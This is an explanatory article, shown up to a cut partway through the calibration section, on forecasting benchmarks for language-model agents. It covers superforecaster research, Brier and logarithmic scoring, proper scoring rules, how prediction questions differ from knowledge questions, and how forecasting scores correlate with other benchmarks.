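# Forecasting as a test of language-model agents: what it measures and how it differs from a knowledge test

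## How people make forecasts and how forecasts are judged

In a forecasting benchmark, researchers ask an AI system for the probabilities of uncertain events and score its answers against what happened. The events may be in the future, or they may be past events that the system has to treat as future ones. Nearly all the systems tested are language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The method comes from research on people. Meteorologists, psychologists and intelligence agencies developed the scoring formula, the question format and the comparison with skilled human forecasters well before anyone applied them to machines.

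*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two broad ways of forecasting. In statistical forecasting, a model extrapolates from many past observations of the same quantity. In judgmental forecasting, a person weighs news, history and general knowledge to arrive at a number. Statistical forecasting works well when data are plentiful and the world changes little. Other questions, such as whether a particular prime minister will resign by New Year, require judgment, and the benchmarks rely heavily on questions of this kind.

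### One question, from wording to score

Everyday predictions are hard to check. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context. A forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can also claim that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. A prediction question is meant to prevent these evasions. It has a fixed rule for settling the answer later, and nobody can know that answer from what is public on the date of the forecast.

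*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reprints in full a forecasting question from Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities on public questions. The question asked whether Starship, the large rocket built by SpaceX, would achieve liftoff before May 1, 2023. A background note told forecasters that SpaceX had received a launch license on April 14 and had called off a launch on April 17 because of a frozen valve. The question opened on April 17 and was due to close on April 30. It would resolve as Yes if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on April 30. Because the rule covered only liftoff, a rocket that blew up a minute into its flight would still count as a Yes.

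Forecasters could enter a probability on any day while the question was open and change it as often as they liked. Each forecast therefore has its own forecast date, the date as of which it is made. The forecaster may use anything public before that date, which makes up the information set, but nothing later. The combined Metaculus forecast began at 0.725 on April 17, fell to about 0.65 the next day and was back up to 0.734 by April 20. Starship lifted off that day, and the question resolved to Yes ten days before its closing date. Resolution means settling a question's answer under its rule.

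The Starship rule needed little more than a clear description, because a rocket launch is easy to observe. Other questions need a definition or a named source. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes a question about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, where "significant" meant at least 20 infected people and five casualties. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) includes a question that asks for the probability that the daily average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecast is due. Météo-France, the French weather service, publishes the data used to determine the answer. Forecasters give a probability for each of eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead, so one wording produces eight questions.

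Once a question has resolved, the usual score is the Brier score. Write f for the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for that forecast is

(f − o)²

and the score for a whole test is the average over its forecasts. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, which makes 0.25 the natural mark for a forecaster with no idea. On the Starship question the crowd's opening forecast scores 0.076, its low point 0.121 and its final forecast 0.071.

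A single score reveals very little about a forecaster's skill. Someone who answered 0.99 to every question would have beaten the crowd on Starship, but would have scored 0.98 on each event that didn't occur. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and over many questions forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

Readers can misread the scores in the psychologists' papers, which use Brier's original formula. It adds the squared error on the "no" side to that on the "yes" side. For a yes-or-no question this doubles the score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 rather than 0 to 1. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event occurs and 1.62 if it does not. On the benchmarks' scale, the same forecast scores 0.01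 or 0.81.

### Tetlock's tournaments and the superforecasters

Much of the human practice behind the benchmarks goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The columnist Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that, in the 1980s, Tetlock noticed eminent analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He began to collect predictions that could later be checked, such as whether apartheid would end without violence or whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. When he published the results in 2005, he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models.

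Tetlock and colleagues interpret his study as showing how well experts typically predict, which leaves open how well anyone could. The experts had nothing to gain or lose from their predictions, Tetlock had promised them anonymity, and he had not designed the exercise to draw out their best work. This interpretation is more cautious than the one that made the study famous, which was that it proved experts are no better than chance.

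In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began sponsoring a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions chosen by the intelligence community. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before January 1, 2012. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers. It began with more than 2,000 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and ran an experiment by randomly assigning them to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. Both the training and the teamwork improved accuracy.

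After the first year, the project placed its 60 best performers, the top 2%, in five teams of 12. These were the first superforecasters. Their scores held up in the second year, when they should have slipped back toward the average if their success had been luck. In Mellers and colleagues' 2014 paper, superforecasters averaged 0.25 on the 0-to-2 scale for forecasts made in the first week of a question, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In a question's last week, the figures were 0.07 and 0.26. A later paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that the expected decline did not appear two years in a row.

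It is harder to tell how much of this was talent. The sixty people chosen as superforecasters got skilled teammates and a flattering title at the same time, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that they do not know how ordinary forecasters would have done with the title, or superforecasters without it. The ordinary participants provide better evidence of lasting skill. Mellers and colleagues (2015) identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed and followed them over the remaining 174. The gap between the groups lasted for the full two years. Because this analysis leaves out the elite teams, neither the title nor elite teammates can explain the gap, though training and ordinary teamwork may explain part of it.

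### What good forecasters do

The first piece of advice from the project's training, and from its later comparison of good and bad forecasters, is to start from a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen. For example, one tournament question was whether the price of Brent crude oil would pass $115 a barrel by a certain date. A sensible forecaster looks first at how far the price is from $115, then at how often it has moved that far in that much time, and only then at the week's oil news.

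Specific knowledge can change a forecast substantially. Another question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by September 30, 2011. Someone who had read that most members favored recognition might have thought it imminent, but someone more familiar with the institution would have known that the permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote.

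Good forecasters also revise their forecasts. In the 2015 paper, frequent updating and time spent deliberating were among the main predictors of accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues add that forecasters both ignore news and overreact to it, and that ignoring it was the bigger problem.

Forecasters can also break a question into parts, each of which is easier to look up and argue about than the whole. Suppose a forecaster on April 17, 2023 gives a probability of 0.9 that SpaceX will fix its valve and try again before the end of the month, and 0.8 that, if it does try, the rocket will lift off in time. Multiplying the two gives a 0.72 probability that it will launch in time, close to the Metaculus crowd's actual forecast.

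Personal traits also matter, but less than the word "superforecaster" suggests. In the 2015 paper, intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of about 0.22 with accuracy, and open-mindedness had a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.30 for team membership.

### Crowds and markets

A group's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' individual forecasts. People err in different directions, so averaging their forecasts cancels many of the errors. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) traces the modern study of this effect to Francis Galton, who more than a century ago analyzed a contest in which hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox.

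Forecasting websites publish such a crowd forecast for each question, but they do not all compute it the same way. According to Halawi and colleagues, Metaculus takes a median that gives more weight to each person's recent forecasts than to their older ones. Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of Tetlock's project, averages the most recent 40% of each person's forecasts. The crowd forecast in a benchmark result therefore depends on the formula used and on which volunteers took part.

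A plain average also tends to be too close to 0.5. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence for Yes, each may reasonably say 0.7, but a person who held all ten pieces would go much higher. The Good Judgment Project therefore pushed its averages away from 0.5, which is called extremizing. One simple method converts the probability to odds, raises the odds to a power greater than 1, and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a probability of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Squaring the odds gives 5.44, or a probability of about 0.84. Tetlock and colleagues credit this kind of aggregation with a 35% improvement over unweighted averaging, compared with about 10% for training over no training and about 10% for teams or markets over working alone. These percentages have different baselines and so can't be added up, but a large part of the project's winning margin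 came from how it combined the volunteers' forecasts.

Prediction markets combine opinions through trade. In the standard design, people buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and buying pushes the price up. The price at any moment can thus serve as a probability. Manifold and Polymarket, two markets from which the benchmarks take questions, broadly work this way. Traders never have to state a probability, so a market doesn't produce individual Brier scores for them, but anyone can score the price. In the IARPA tournament, teams and markets improved accuracy by about the same amount.

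Halawi and colleagues also scored the crowd forecasts on these sites for yes-or-no questions over the years. The scores were 0.130 for Metaculus, 0.134 for Good Judgment Open, 0.155 for Manifold and 0.158 for Polymarket. These scores are not a sound basis for ranking the sites, because each site has its own questions and some questions are easier than others.

### Language models and the first tests

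A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given the Starship question with its background note and its rule, it can produce a probability. Its training data covers events only up to its training cutoff, according to its developer. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4 in November 2023 with a stated cutoff of April 2023. That model would have little information about the following summer unless someone supplied the news.

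An agent is a language model with tools, such as search, and instructions that let it take many steps before answering, so it can look up the news itself. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The model starts from the question and the available information, chooses an action such as a search or a calculation, reads the result, and chooses again until it issues a forecast. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, with a model that answers immediately at the bottom of the scale.

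In 2022, Zou and colleagues released Autocast, a forecasting test for language models with 6,707 questions from Metaculus and two other tournaments. It came with more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date, so that a model could read only what had appeared before a question closed or resolved. On yes-or-no questions, their best model picked the right side 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 92% for the human crowd. The crowd figure uses its last forecast before each question closed, when most of the news was available. Two years later, Halawi and colleagues built a system in which language models wrote search queries, filtered and summarized the resulting articles, and made several forecasts, which were then averaged. On 914 questions that opened in June 2023 or later, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, where lower is better, compared with 0.208 for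 the best model without news and 0.149 for the crowd.

Question sets of this kind become less useful over time, because each new model has a later training cutoff and its training data may include the answers. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench to avoid this problem. It issues 1,000 new questions every two weeks, all of them still open when the forecasts are submitted. In its first comparison with people, in 2024, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.096, the median of 500 members of the public 0.121, and the best language model 0.122. That model was given the crowd's forecast on the market questions; the best model without that help scored 0.136. Harford reports that by October 2026 the best specialized AI systems were within a tenth of a point of the superforecasters on ForecastBench's 100-point index, although the two groups had answered different questions.

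## How a prediction question differs from a knowledge question

Whether a question calls for a forecast depends on the date from which the forecaster has to answer it. On April 17, 2023, nobody could look up whether Starship would lift off before May 1, but now anyone can find the answer in the public record.

Xu and colleagues put this formally. Write I for the information set and Z for the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The forecaster reports

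P(Z = 1 | I)

which is the probability of a Yes given that information, and learns Z only later. In a prediction question, the information set does not give the value of Z, and a fixed rule determines how to settle it afterward. In a knowledge question, the answer is already on record somewhere when someone asks. "What is the capital of Mongolia?" is a knowledge question, and so is nearly everything in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects that AI developers have long used to compare language models.

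Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, asked both kinds of question about the same text. They ran Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modeled on Civilization, with computer-controlled players. They paused each game at turn 60 and wrote a report on the state of play, with tables of each civilization's cities, technologies and treasury. Some questions were about turn 60, so the report contained the answer. Others were about turns 90 to 270, such as how many cities a civilization called Komi would have at turn 240. On yes-or-no questions about turn 60, the nine models in the main comparison all had Brier scores below 0.032. On yes-or-no questions about later turns, the same models scored between 0.220 and 0.313. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The models could evidently read the report, so misreading explains little of their error about the later turns.

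### What the difference changes

An agent can answer a knowledge question from its training data or by searching the web. Neither can supply the outcome of an event that has not happened. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) make this point about their test in *WorldCup Arena*, in which six models with web search forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 soccer World Cup before kickoff. Training data still helps, because a model trained on decades of results can estimate how often favorites win. It can start from that base rate, but it still has to work out the forecast.

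A knowledge question has one correct answer, and anyone unsure of it could look it up. The best response to a prediction question is normally a probability between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.7 may have given the best available answer even if the event doesn't happen.

Knowledge tests can also take confidence into account, by rewarding a model for recognizing what it doesn't know. A later and larger *ForecastBench-Sim* paper, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), includes a test of 206 statements about the inner workings of Micropolis, the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity. Models could answer True, False or Unknown, for 1 point if right, −2 if wrong and 0 for Unknown. A model that is right with probability p expects p − 2(1 − p) points from answering True or False, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. But a model that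 knew the game's code perfectly would never need to answer Unknown, whereas a forecaster who had read everything public would still be uncertain about most prediction questions.

This uncertainty makes the best possible score hard to know. On a knowledge test it is 100%, give or take mistakes in the answer key. For a forecast, suppose the event has probability q given everything public. The expected Brier score of a forecast f is

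q(f − 1)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

If the forecaster says exactly q, the term (f − q)² is zero, but no forecast can reduce the term q(1 − q), which is 0.21 when q is 0.7 and 0.25 when q is 0.5. Nobody knows q for real events, so an average score of 0.15 could be close to perfect on one set of questions and mediocre on another.

Simulated worlds are an exception. In the larger study, Lee and colleagues saved each simulated world at a chosen moment and replayed it 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurs estimates q, so they could score (f − q)² by itself. Even here a perfect score may be impossible, because the replays start from the complete saved state and the models receive only a written report of it.

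A single forecast is also much weaker evidence of ability than a single factual answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, give the example of distinguishing a well-calibrated forecast of 70% from a poorly calibrated one of 60%. If the true probability is 70%, the better forecaster scores 0.07 better than the other when the event happens and 0.13 worse when it doesn't, so the worse forecaster gets the better score on 30% of questions. The average advantage is only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes about 340 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* puts the number of hard questions needed to separate a good forecaster from a great one at more than 1,000. By contrast, one correct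 answer to an obscure factual question that isn't multiple choice is fair evidence that a model knows the fact or can find it.

The two kinds of question also become obsolete for different reasons. A knowledge question keeps its answer for years, but it stops being useful once the answer has entered the training data or every model gets it right. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A prediction question becomes a knowledge question when it resolves. After that, it can test forecasting only in a backtest, with models that learned nothing from after the forecast date. A question with a ten-year horizon remains usable for a decade, but forecasts on it can't be graded until the end of that period.

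### Hard cases

Suppose that in late October an agent has to estimate how much the UK economy grew between July and September. The quarter is over, but the Office for National Statistics will not publish its first estimate until November. This is a prediction question because the figure isn't in the information set, which contains only public information. It remains a prediction question even if a statistician has already seen the figure. Xu and colleagues' definition explicitly covers this case, since it allows targets that are "future or currently unobserved."

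The growth question needs a more careful rule than most because statistical offices revise their figures, and the rule must specify which estimate counts. ForecastBench uses the latest available data to settle the questions it builds from datasets, so the correct answer can change after the first publication. Some of the answer may also be public already. By late October the office has published monthly figures for July and August, so most of the remaining uncertainty concerns September and possible revisions.

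An unpublished experimental result can also be the subject of a prediction question. A drug company may have known for weeks whether its trial succeeded, but for everyone else the outcome is a prediction question as long as the rule names the publication that will settle it. In the Freeciv test, the researchers generated the later turns before they scored the forecasts but kept them hidden, so the questions were still predictions. The task in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), predicting a language model's benchmark score from a description of the benchmark, is also a prediction question unless the score is already in a published table. In that case it is a knowledge question, however much the model reasons to reach its estimate.

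The result of an experiment or an official statistic may also never appear. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of the questions that their system had written and settled automatically. The expert judged that three should have been annulled because the source they named had no usable data. For one of them, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

A question about a past event is ordinarily a knowledge question, even if the model never learned the answer. A model whose training ended in April 2023 can only guess who won an election that August, but the answer is on record. Similarly, a person who has never heard who won the 1911 Tour de France isn't forecasting when they guess the winner. The question becomes a prediction question if the tester sets a forecast date before the event and restricts the agent to information that was public before that date. Epoch AI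 describes one such test, Bench to the Future 3, which uses 1,907 settled questions and a frozen snapshot of the internet. These questions test prediction only if the restriction works, and later information can get in through search results, training data or the choice of questions.

A question about a quantity already on record is a knowledge question, even when answering it looks very much like forecasting. For example, a model asked without a search tool how many cattle Uruguay had in 2019 might reason from the country's area and beef exports, then give a range with a stated confidence. This takes some of the same skills as forecasting, and the tester can use the same scoring formula, but checking the agricultural statistics would settle the question.

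At the other extreme, some events are almost certain on the forecast date. On September 28, 2025, ForecastBench asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-meter individual medley a month later. No source could settle the answer yet, so it was a prediction question, but answering 98% took little skill. Bosse and colleagues planned to discard questions if a simple forecaster gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few.

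Questions with near-certain answers can still reveal differences between forecasters if there are many such questions. In Micropolis, Lee and colleagues asked 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, such as rare disasters. The average true probability was 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Anyone using a model to decide which risks to ignore would want to know where its average falls in that range.

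The answer to a prediction question can also become known before the deadline. Starship left the launchpad on April 20, which settled the answer as Yes, so a forecast made on April 21 would have tested whether the forecaster had seen the news.

### The case for forecasting as a test of agents

People who build forecasting benchmarks make a broadly similar argument for them. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger call forecasting a valuable proxy for general intelligence. Metaculus gives a longer list of forecasting's advantages over reasoning benchmarks when introducing FutureEval, its test of AI forecasters. The argument has five premises, some much stronger than others.

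The most secure premise of a forecasting test is that an agent cannot have memorized the answers. If a question is still open when the agent submits its forecast, no training data can contain the outcome, but the data can contain other people's forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model that has read the page, or finds it by searching, can repeat the crowd's probability and score well. Any live test therefore rules out memorized outcomes, but it measures the agent's own forecasting only if no good public forecast exists or if the test measures what the agent adds to one.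 Backtests, which use questions that have already been resolved, need separate evidence that the agent had no access to later information.

Many forecasting questions reward an agent for searching, weighing conflicting evidence and stating its uncertainty, but a simple rule often performs as well. In the World Cup test, the six models picked the right result in 63.9% of matches on average. Always picking the bookmaker's favorite would have been right in 64.4%, and the models picked the favorite in 86% to 90% of matches. They had to name a single result, so the test did not measure stated uncertainty.

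The result is starker in Freeciv, where Lee and colleagues compared 24 models with a formula that averages how often the same thing happened in other games. On 750 questions about events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, the formula's expected Brier score was 0.074 above the ideal, while the best model's was 0.103 above it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had a report on one game and no access to the others. Still, to show that an agent weighs evidence well, a test has to include questions on which such formulas do badly, and report the formula's score next to the agent's. It also has to let the agent act. ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard gives models no tools or news, so it measures what a model can do with the question alone and doesn't measure how well an agent searches.

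Events also determine the grade, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds convincing. But someone still has to find out what happened and apply the question's rule. Bosse and colleagues gave this job to language-model agents. Their three main agents disagreed on 131 of 1,499 questions. An expert checked 100 of the final decisions and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of about 5%. They also estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

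Errors of this size matter when forecasters' scores are close. A forecaster who gives 0.95 to the outcome that occurred should score 0.0025, but scores 0.9025 if the resolver records the opposite outcome. Two such mistakes in 100 questions add 0.018 to the average. In the same study, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 was 0.015. The mistakes affect every forecaster on the same questions, so they distort the ranking less than the scores, but they add the largest penalty for forecasters who were most confident in the correct outcome.

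Some forecasting tests base part of the grade on human opinion. Under ForecastBench's original design, a forecast on an unresolved market question gets a provisional score based on its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. Until the question resolves, an agent loses points for disagreeing with the crowd, even if the agent is right. Grades depend least on human opinion when a question is about a published number or an easily observed event and is scored after it resolves.

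It is less clear whether forecasting has a ceiling at human level. On an exam with a fixed answer key, nobody can score above full marks, and several tests stop being useful once models reach that score. Metaculus argues that forecasting will not hit such a limit, because question writers can always ask about something more specific or further in the future. Those questions are harder, but they are not necessarily better tests. A coin toss, for example, is very hard to predict but doesn't separate good forecasters from bad ones. If the best human forecasters are already near the limit of what is predictable, AI systems will level off just above them.

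Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* examines the evidence for such a limit, including a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and box-office takings. But sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close, so their results are unusually hard to predict. In that study, the markets beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points on sports, while professional forecasters beat it by about 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions. The post roughly estimates that, for events that a good market prices at 50% and that do happen, the best possible AI would give an average probability of between 54% and 62%.

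Simulation is a firmer way to test whether current forecasts could be better. Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast infections in a simulated epidemic, and compared them with a standard textbook equation that used only the numbers in the report. Only 7 of the 24 models beat the equation, so most of them could have done better with the information they had. This does not show how close the best human forecasters are to the highest possible accuracy on real questions. That limit depends on the events being forecast and differs from subject to subject, whereas people set the limit in an exam.

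The last premise is that the ability is useful in itself. Unlike a good score on an academic exam, a good forecast can directly improve a decision. But decision makers often need something that the benchmarks leave out. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament project, points out that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, while most of the company's clients want a full range of probabilities and the reasons behind them. FutureEval includes numeric and multiple-choice questions. No real-world test can fully check forecasts of a choice's effects. A government deciding on a vaccination campaign wants to know what will happen with the campaign and without it, but only one of those futures will occur.

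The more accurate of two forecasts on the same test can be less useful for making a decision. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people and language models rank 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. The ranking by the best of three trained investors had a correlation of 0.45 with the money eventually raised, compared with 0.19 for the combined ranking of 346 managers. Yet the managers' top five projects captured 85% of the value at stake, compared with 50% for the investor's top five, because the managers' mistakes were mostly about the order of mediocre projects. A forecasting score is the best guide to usefulness when the questions resemble the decision at hand and the score penalizes the mistakes that would do the most harm in that decision.

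### How forecasting scores relate to other benchmarks

Researchers use rank correlations to check whether forecasting tests measure something separate from other benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Pairs of AI benchmarks tend to have high correlations. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. These correlations are high partly because the models were released at different times, and a model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at almost anything.

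In the ForecastBench paper, which has the earliest figures, Karger and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between models' Brier scores and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The sign is negative because lower Brier scores are better. The correlation with the logarithm of the computing power used in training was −0.67, though this was only marginally significant. Models that people preferred, or that took more computation to train, thus tended to forecast better, but neither measure is a test of knowledge.

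More recent comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Lee and colleagues report its rank correlation with four forecasting tests, including Prophet Arena, which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

| Forecasting test | Models compared | Rank correlation with the index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
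| FutureEval | 18 | 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| ForecastBench-Sim | 24 | 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.88 |

These figures are about as high as those between ordinary benchmarks. Scores on the forecasting tests correlate with one another to a similar degree, at 0.86 between FutureEval and Prophet Arena, 0.77 between FutureEval and ForecastBench, and 0.60 between ForecastBench and Prophet Arena. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test in simulated worlds, also reports positive correlations with real-world forecasting scores.

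Two forecasting tests might rank models similarly only because generally capable models do well on both. To check for a separate forecasting skill, Lee and colleagues removed the part of each ranking that the capabilities index could account for and correlated what was left. After this adjustment, their simulated test had a correlation of 0.59 with FutureEval, 0.67 with Prophet Arena and −0.25 with ForecastBench, and all three intervals include zero. There may be a forecasting skill beyond general capability, but 9 to 18 models per comparison are too few to establish it.

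Comparing forecasting with a knowledge test, for which MMLU is a reasonable choice, would address more directly how prediction questions differ from knowledge questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to MMLU's 14,042 questions and concluded that the overall score mainly reflects the ability to retrieve facts.

Csaszar and colleagues compared 19 models' accuracy on the Kickstarter projects with their scores on three other tests. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, explained 4% of the variation in accuracy, and scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, explained 9%. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that require specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning, explained 32%. Only this last relationship was statistically significant. The researchers infer that foresight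 depends more on synthesizing information than on retrieving it.

Thirty projects are a small sample for that conclusion. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 new projects, the two rankings of the models had a correlation of only about 0.54, so a good part of each model's result was luck. Humanity's Last Exam also tests a lot of knowledge. By contrast, *SimBench* (2025), which scores models on how well they simulate human behavior, reports a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro. This closer match would make sense if estimating things already on record depends more on stored knowledge than forecasting does, but the two studies used different models and statistics.

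The Micropolis study suggests that knowledge of the relevant subject matters a good deal in forecasting. Models that scored higher on 206 statements about the game also made better forecasts about moderately likely events in the game's cities, with a rank correlation of 0.81, or 0.59 after adjustment for general capability. For rare events, the correlation was 0.58 before adjustment and 0.12 after. These results call for some caution because an AI model, Claude Fable, drafted the statements and then came first on the test. If the pattern is real, knowing how a city works helps a model judge which of two ordinary outcomes is likelier, but helps it much less in judging whether a disaster has a 1% or a 10% chance.

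## How forecasts are scored and what the scores reward

If one forecaster gives a rare disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, the scoring formula determines how much that difference affects their scores. Scoring formulas also differ in whether forecasters score best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports f. As the formula in the previous section shows, the expected Brier score is

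(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero at f = q and positive everywhere else, so the honest report has the best expected score. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if they report 0.7. Exaggerating to 0.9 worsens their expected score to 0.25, the same score they would get by always answering 50%.

A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the absolute error, |f − o|, is not proper. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q, the expected absolute error is q + f(1 − 2q). This is linear in f, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless q is 0.5. For example, a forecaster whose belief is 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42 when reporting 0.7 and 0.30 when reporting 1.

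Plain accuracy is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance is equally likely to be right whether they report 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. Accuracy is therefore not strictly proper, because an honest report scores no better on average than any other report on the same side of 50%. Accuracy also reveals little about skill at forecasting unlikely events, since a forecaster who answers No to every question with a 5% chance will be right about 95% of the time. Paleka and colleagues accept it as a sanity check but not as the main measure on yes-or-no questions.

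The main strictly proper alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f), which is highest at f = q. The two scores differ most near 0 and 1. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 0.99 and 0.999 have nearly the same Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of exactly 1 that turns out wrong has a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

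The Brier and logarithmic scores can therefore rank two mistakes in opposite order. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% for an event with a true chance of 1%, and another says 55% for a fair coin. On average, the first mistake adds 0.00008 to the Brier score and the second adds 0.0025, about 30 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the average penalty is 0.014 for the first mistake and 0.005 for the second, so the error about the rare event counts nearly three times as much. This makes the logarithmic score better for testing whether an agent can tell a remote risk from a negligible one. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranks models by a score based on logarithmic scores, whereas ForecastBench and FutureSearch's Bench to the Future tests use the Brier score.

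### The Brier Index

Brier scores are hard to read because they are in squared units. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose a conversion that ForecastBench has adopted for its leaderboard:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A higher index is better. A forecaster scores 100 for perfect foresight, 50 for always answering 50%, and 0 for being completely confident in the wrong answer every time. One Brier score on the leaderboard is 0.103, whose square root is 0.321, which gives an index of 67.9. Another is 0.086, whose square root is 0.293, which gives 70.7. The post reports 70.6, presumably because its calculation starts from an unrounded score.

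An index of 70.6 is the score a forecaster would get by giving 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. It is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. A forecaster who gave 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side of 50% every time but score only 51.

The conversion also stretches the top of the scale. Improving the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20 adds 5.3 points to the index, but improving it from 0.10 to 0.05 adds 9.3. A trend that is straight on one scale is therefore curved on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues extended a straight line through the models' past results to estimate when they would reach the superforecasters' score. Changing the scale alone moved that date from March to May 2027.

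The post originally described the index as strictly proper, but this was corrected in March 2026 after readers objected. For a single question the index is 100 × (1 − |f − o|), which falls linearly as the absolute error grows, so it rewards reports of 0 or 1. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as questions are added. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance, the best report is very close to 70%. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores first and converts only the average, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score.

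### Calibration and its limits

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events it rates at 70% occur. To measure this, researchers usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

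Σ (nₖ / N) × |fₖ − oₖ|

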